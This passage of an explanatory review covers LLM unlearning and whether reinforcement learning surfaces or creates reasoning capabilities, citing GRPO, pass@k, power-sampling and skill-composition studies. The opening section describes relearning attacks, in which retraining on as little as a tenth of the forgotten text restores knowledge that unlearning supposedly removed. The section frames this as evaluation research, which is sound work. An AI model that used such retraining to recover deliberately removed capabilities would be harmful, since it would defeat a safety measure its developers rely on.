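Both models had nearly stopped working after unlearning, but the second model's hidden states had moved much further from the original model's, scoring about 133 on a measure of this shift compared with about 12 for the first. The researchers could therefore have predicted which model would recover. Retraining on the targeted text may have retaught some of it. Accuracy also returned almost to its original level on the other text, which the retraining is less likely to have retaught.

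The second model resisted relearning because it was broken, not because it had lost only the targeted knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some regained little of the targeted knowledge only because their general behaviour had collapsed. A version produced by RMU, a common unlearning method, had changed mainly on the targeted material, and it regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Testers therefore need to check unrelated abilities before treating slow relearning as a sign that knowledge was removed.

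Researchers are also starting to treat slow relearning as a goal in itself. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes methods with this aim, but such a method might work by making the network harder to train instead of removing information. Deeb and Roger examined an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, and a more thorough version of their test recovered as much accuracy as they got from the original model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers better evidence of progress. It compared models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning and found that retraining recovered less with its method, including on questions that the retraining didn't cover.

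In one experiment, Xu and colleagues came close to erasing only the targeted text. Accuracy on it fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, while accuracy on other text fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. Retraining on unrelated data raised accuracy on the targeted text to just 31.5%. They call the loss only "seemingly irreversible" because they didn't retrain that model on any of the targeted text. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of that text restored performance.

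Removal seems more dependable when the new model doesn't reuse the old weights. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then trained a fresh network to imitate its outputs. The fresh network relearned the unwanted capability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that never had it. Starting the new network from a heavily disturbed copy of the old weights could work as well as retraining from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

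## Whether reinforcement learning surfaces capabilities or creates them

Reinforcement learning can make a language model much better at mathematics or programming without showing it any solutions. The model writes its own answers, and the only feedback is whether each one is right. This training might create new capabilities, or only make the model show existing ones more reliably. Experiments from 2026 have found both effects, depending on the task and on what the model could do beforehand. Researchers in 2025 had often argued as if one answer had to cover every case.

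### Learning from checked answers

The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests to pass. A common version, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say 16, sampling each token from its probabilities.
2. A checker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
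3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average.
4. A gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so right answers get an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Many versions also divide these advantages by the spread of the scores. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the question.

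This happens often on hard questions. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so more than 98% of the groups are wasted.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs for reinforcement learning to work. They trained small models on 9 million text games in which a player might try a key on a locked chest and, if it kept failing, switch to a hammer. They controlled how often these games showed a timely switch. When timely switches made up at most 1 in 232 decisions, no model learned to switch in any of 90 reinforcement learning runs. Training even reduced the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. But with four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded at the 1-in-232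 level.

The best predictor was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch. A run had even odds when this number was about 35. A model with a 0.1% success rate would need roughly 2,200 groups of 16 to reach it. The threshold varied with the learning rate and model size, so it may be quite different for a large language model.

In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, it became far more likely to switch for an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative during training. Reinforcement learning needs some successes, but they don't all have to come from the case that later improves.

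### Pass@k and rare successes

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, pass@k is 1% at k = 1 and about 92% at k = 256. For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 69 onward.

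No particular k marks the point at which a rare success stops counting as a capability. One consideration is how easily guessing would succeed, since even random tokens would produce a correct answer with a large enough k. Someone guessing among four options will be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Answers on AIME, a US school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64% of sets of 1,024 random guesses would include the right one.

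A model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind a base model's rare successes. They looked at 25 school maths problems that the model solved occasionally but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. Luck is less of a concern with code, which rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

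The usefulness of repeated attempts also depends on whether the user can pick out a right answer. A programmer with good tests can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes, so a 1% success rate per attempt gives her working code 92% of the time, but a student with 256 answers to a maths problem may have no way to tell which is right.

A 1% success rate is enough for reinforcement learning, since about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If those successes are more frequent than guessing would produce and rest on sound reasoning, the model probably had most of the required capability before reinforcement learning. Zero successes are harder to interpret, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

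### Evidence that training mostly surfaces capabilities

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

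On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time added no fundamentally new reasoning, but left open whether longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction would. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more questions lost a verified success after training than gained one.

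One explanation is *sharpening*, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is more certain of. This helps if the model tends to be more certain of better responses. A good answer may be more probable than any other single answer and still rarely appear, because thousands of less probable answers together outweigh it. The model has hidden knowledge in the sense that it gives the good answer the highest probability, but finding that answer takes a lot of computation.

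If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce the same gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a model might begin an answer with A, which leads to one whole answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three whole answers with probability 0.2 each. Squaring these probabilities gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. Low-temperature sampling, the usual shortcut, sharpens one token at a time. It would give A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B would remain more likely.

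Karan and Du used the fourth power. Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly over all possible answers, so their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing probabilities. It never sees the right answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO training on mathematics only:

| Method | Maths problems (MATH500) | Coding problems (HumanEval) |
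|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training on the maths problems, but generated about nine times as many tokens. Low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67%, so most of the gain did not require power sampling.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base. On 2025 AIME problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most probable token (13.3%), while the trained model scored 22.9%. On the 2024 problems, it did no better than ordinary sampling. Flaws in the sampler may partly explain these results, because it left more answers unfinished and caused more repetition, so the low scores don't prove that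 the base model lacked the solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write answers, substituting the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

The base model could carry out most of the work once steered. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% chosen by the trained model comes to roughly 250 tokens per answer. Those tokens may have included the hardest decisions, much as a transplanted attention pattern can supply the hardest part of a task.

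### What makes up the gain

A model can also score higher after training because it finishes more answers within the length limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measures this effect by comparing 20 released models with the models they started from. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem. The paper divides the change in pass@1 into *finishing* more answers within the limit, *reliability* on finished answers, and *reach*. Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight answers and got them all wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the trained model did the same.

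With each model held to the length limit used in its training, the average gains on physics were 1.7 points for finishing, 2.6 for reliability and 0.3 for reach. The gain in reach was at most 2.1 points on all four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these apparent advances held up after more sampling or a closer reading.

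Eight attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not solve a problem, so the measure should, if anything, overstate what training added. But it leaves out problems on which the starting model ran out of space. The starting models had already learned to write long reasoning, mostly from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

Much of an early gain can also come from learning the required format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that about 86% of the growth in the internal features it tracked came within the first 50 steps, when the model was mainly learning the format. Another 2,000 steps of training after an apparent plateau raised accuracy on a lenient measure from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short run can therefore miss a slower improvement in reasoning.

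### Whether base models really overtake trained ones

The evidence for the crossing pass@k curves that began the dispute is weaker than it first appeared. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), the statistician Chen Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Establishing a real crossover requires evidence that the trained model is ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Only one of the nine models met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of models tested.

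Length limits could create or conceal a crossover. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR, and no crossover appeared. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens on the same problems, the base model overtook DeepScaleR, and the difference was statistically clear.

Chen Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at a k somewhere between 11 and 63. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss at any k up to 128. A separate experiment trained one small base model with four versions of GRPO. All four resulting models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

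Uniform sharpening doesn't explain these losses. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training with ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning, the model solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Training improved the model on most hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It usually still failed when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue. Reinforcement learning can therefore surface one capability while suppressing another, and average pass@k shows only the net effect.

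### Success where the base model had none

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL in 2025, claimed that prolonged training could let a model solve some problems that its base model could not, even with extensive sampling. Such a claim is hard to check in a model whose pretraining text nobody has fully examined. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built a small world in which they controlled the pretraining and could check every step.

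The model learned to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems in these groups with 16 attempts.

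The trained model had learned shortcuts that combined several rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. The model could discover such shortcuts during training because 60% of the training problems had solutions short enough to write out in full. It received rewards on these and used what it learned on harder problems, so it didn't need to solve the hardest ones early in training.

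Training the model only on its own successful answers improved it faster at first, but the gains levelled off because right answers sometimes contained invalid steps and the model copied those too. GRPO also trains on wrong answers, so it makes a step less likely if the step is more common in wrong answers than in right ones to the same problem.

Qwen3-4B, a larger model, behaved similarly. After being taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used a kind of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

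This is good evidence that training created new procedures. It is weaker evidence that the earlier models were incapable of solving the problems, because the difficulty came from the length limit. With more tokens, those models might have reached some of the same answers by applying one rule at a time.

### New skills from old ones

Even if training only makes familiar steps more reliable, it can turn a task that a model almost never completes into one that it often does. This is because success rates multiply across steps, as they do across the tokens of an exact-match answer. On a task with 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from about 1 in 27,000 to 36%. The model could already do each step before training, but 1,024 attempts at the whole task would probably all have failed.

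A model may also know two skills without knowing how to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which models learned individual functions such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). If g doubles each letter of a word and f reverses the word, the combination turns "cat" into "ttaacc". Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine functions, and the skill transferred to new settings.

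Other attempts to reproduce this kind of learning have had mixed results. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints performed each skill reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest number of worked examples of combined tasks was enough to start learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same for chains of algebra problems. After fine-tuning on two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in the fine-tuning, it didn't help, even though the model could solve the separate parts.

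The most likely explanation is that the models differed in how often they combined skills by chance before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues suspect that Yuan's models had already learned ways of combining skills during pretraining. In their own experiment, models learned shortcuts only if the pretraining data contained reductions one after another, and not if the same number of reductions were scattered among other steps.

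Once a model can combine skills, training can extend that ability. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on single problems. For a model with 30 billion, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained to reach a target number by arithmetic could handle more numbers than they were given in training, and could use unfamiliar arrangements of the operations.

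A teacher can supply the first successes when a model has none. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions may have taught the models something new, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning could have done alone.

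### Longer tasks and different starting points

The results of Yue and colleagues came from models that wrote one answer and stopped. Agents that use tools can react to the results of their actions, and among these agents, trained models have kept their lead more often. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as k grew on coding, database, tool-use and navigation tasks.

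The trained agents' individual decisions were no better on average than the base model's. From the same position, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of coding cases and 42.8% of navigation cases. After a deliberate mistake, however, it chose better in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. The trained model's individual actions were also fairly likely under the base model, but the whole sequence was very unlikely. Training seems to have made the models better at staying on track over a long task, and their advantage shrank or disappeared when they had only a few turns.

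*KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would catch up, since other base models needed dozens or hundreds.

None of these studies compares a leading company's strongest model with its base model, and most use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. They therefore cannot establish a limit on how much training with more compute, harder tasks or better exploration could add. A theoretical result in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) suggests why the starting model will continue to matter. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, improving much on the base model can, in the worst case, require checking exponentially many answers.

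The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the order of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school maths problems. When fine-tuning on solutions came first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model's answers. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, so rare early successes can help predict which checkpoints are ready to learn from reinforcement learning.
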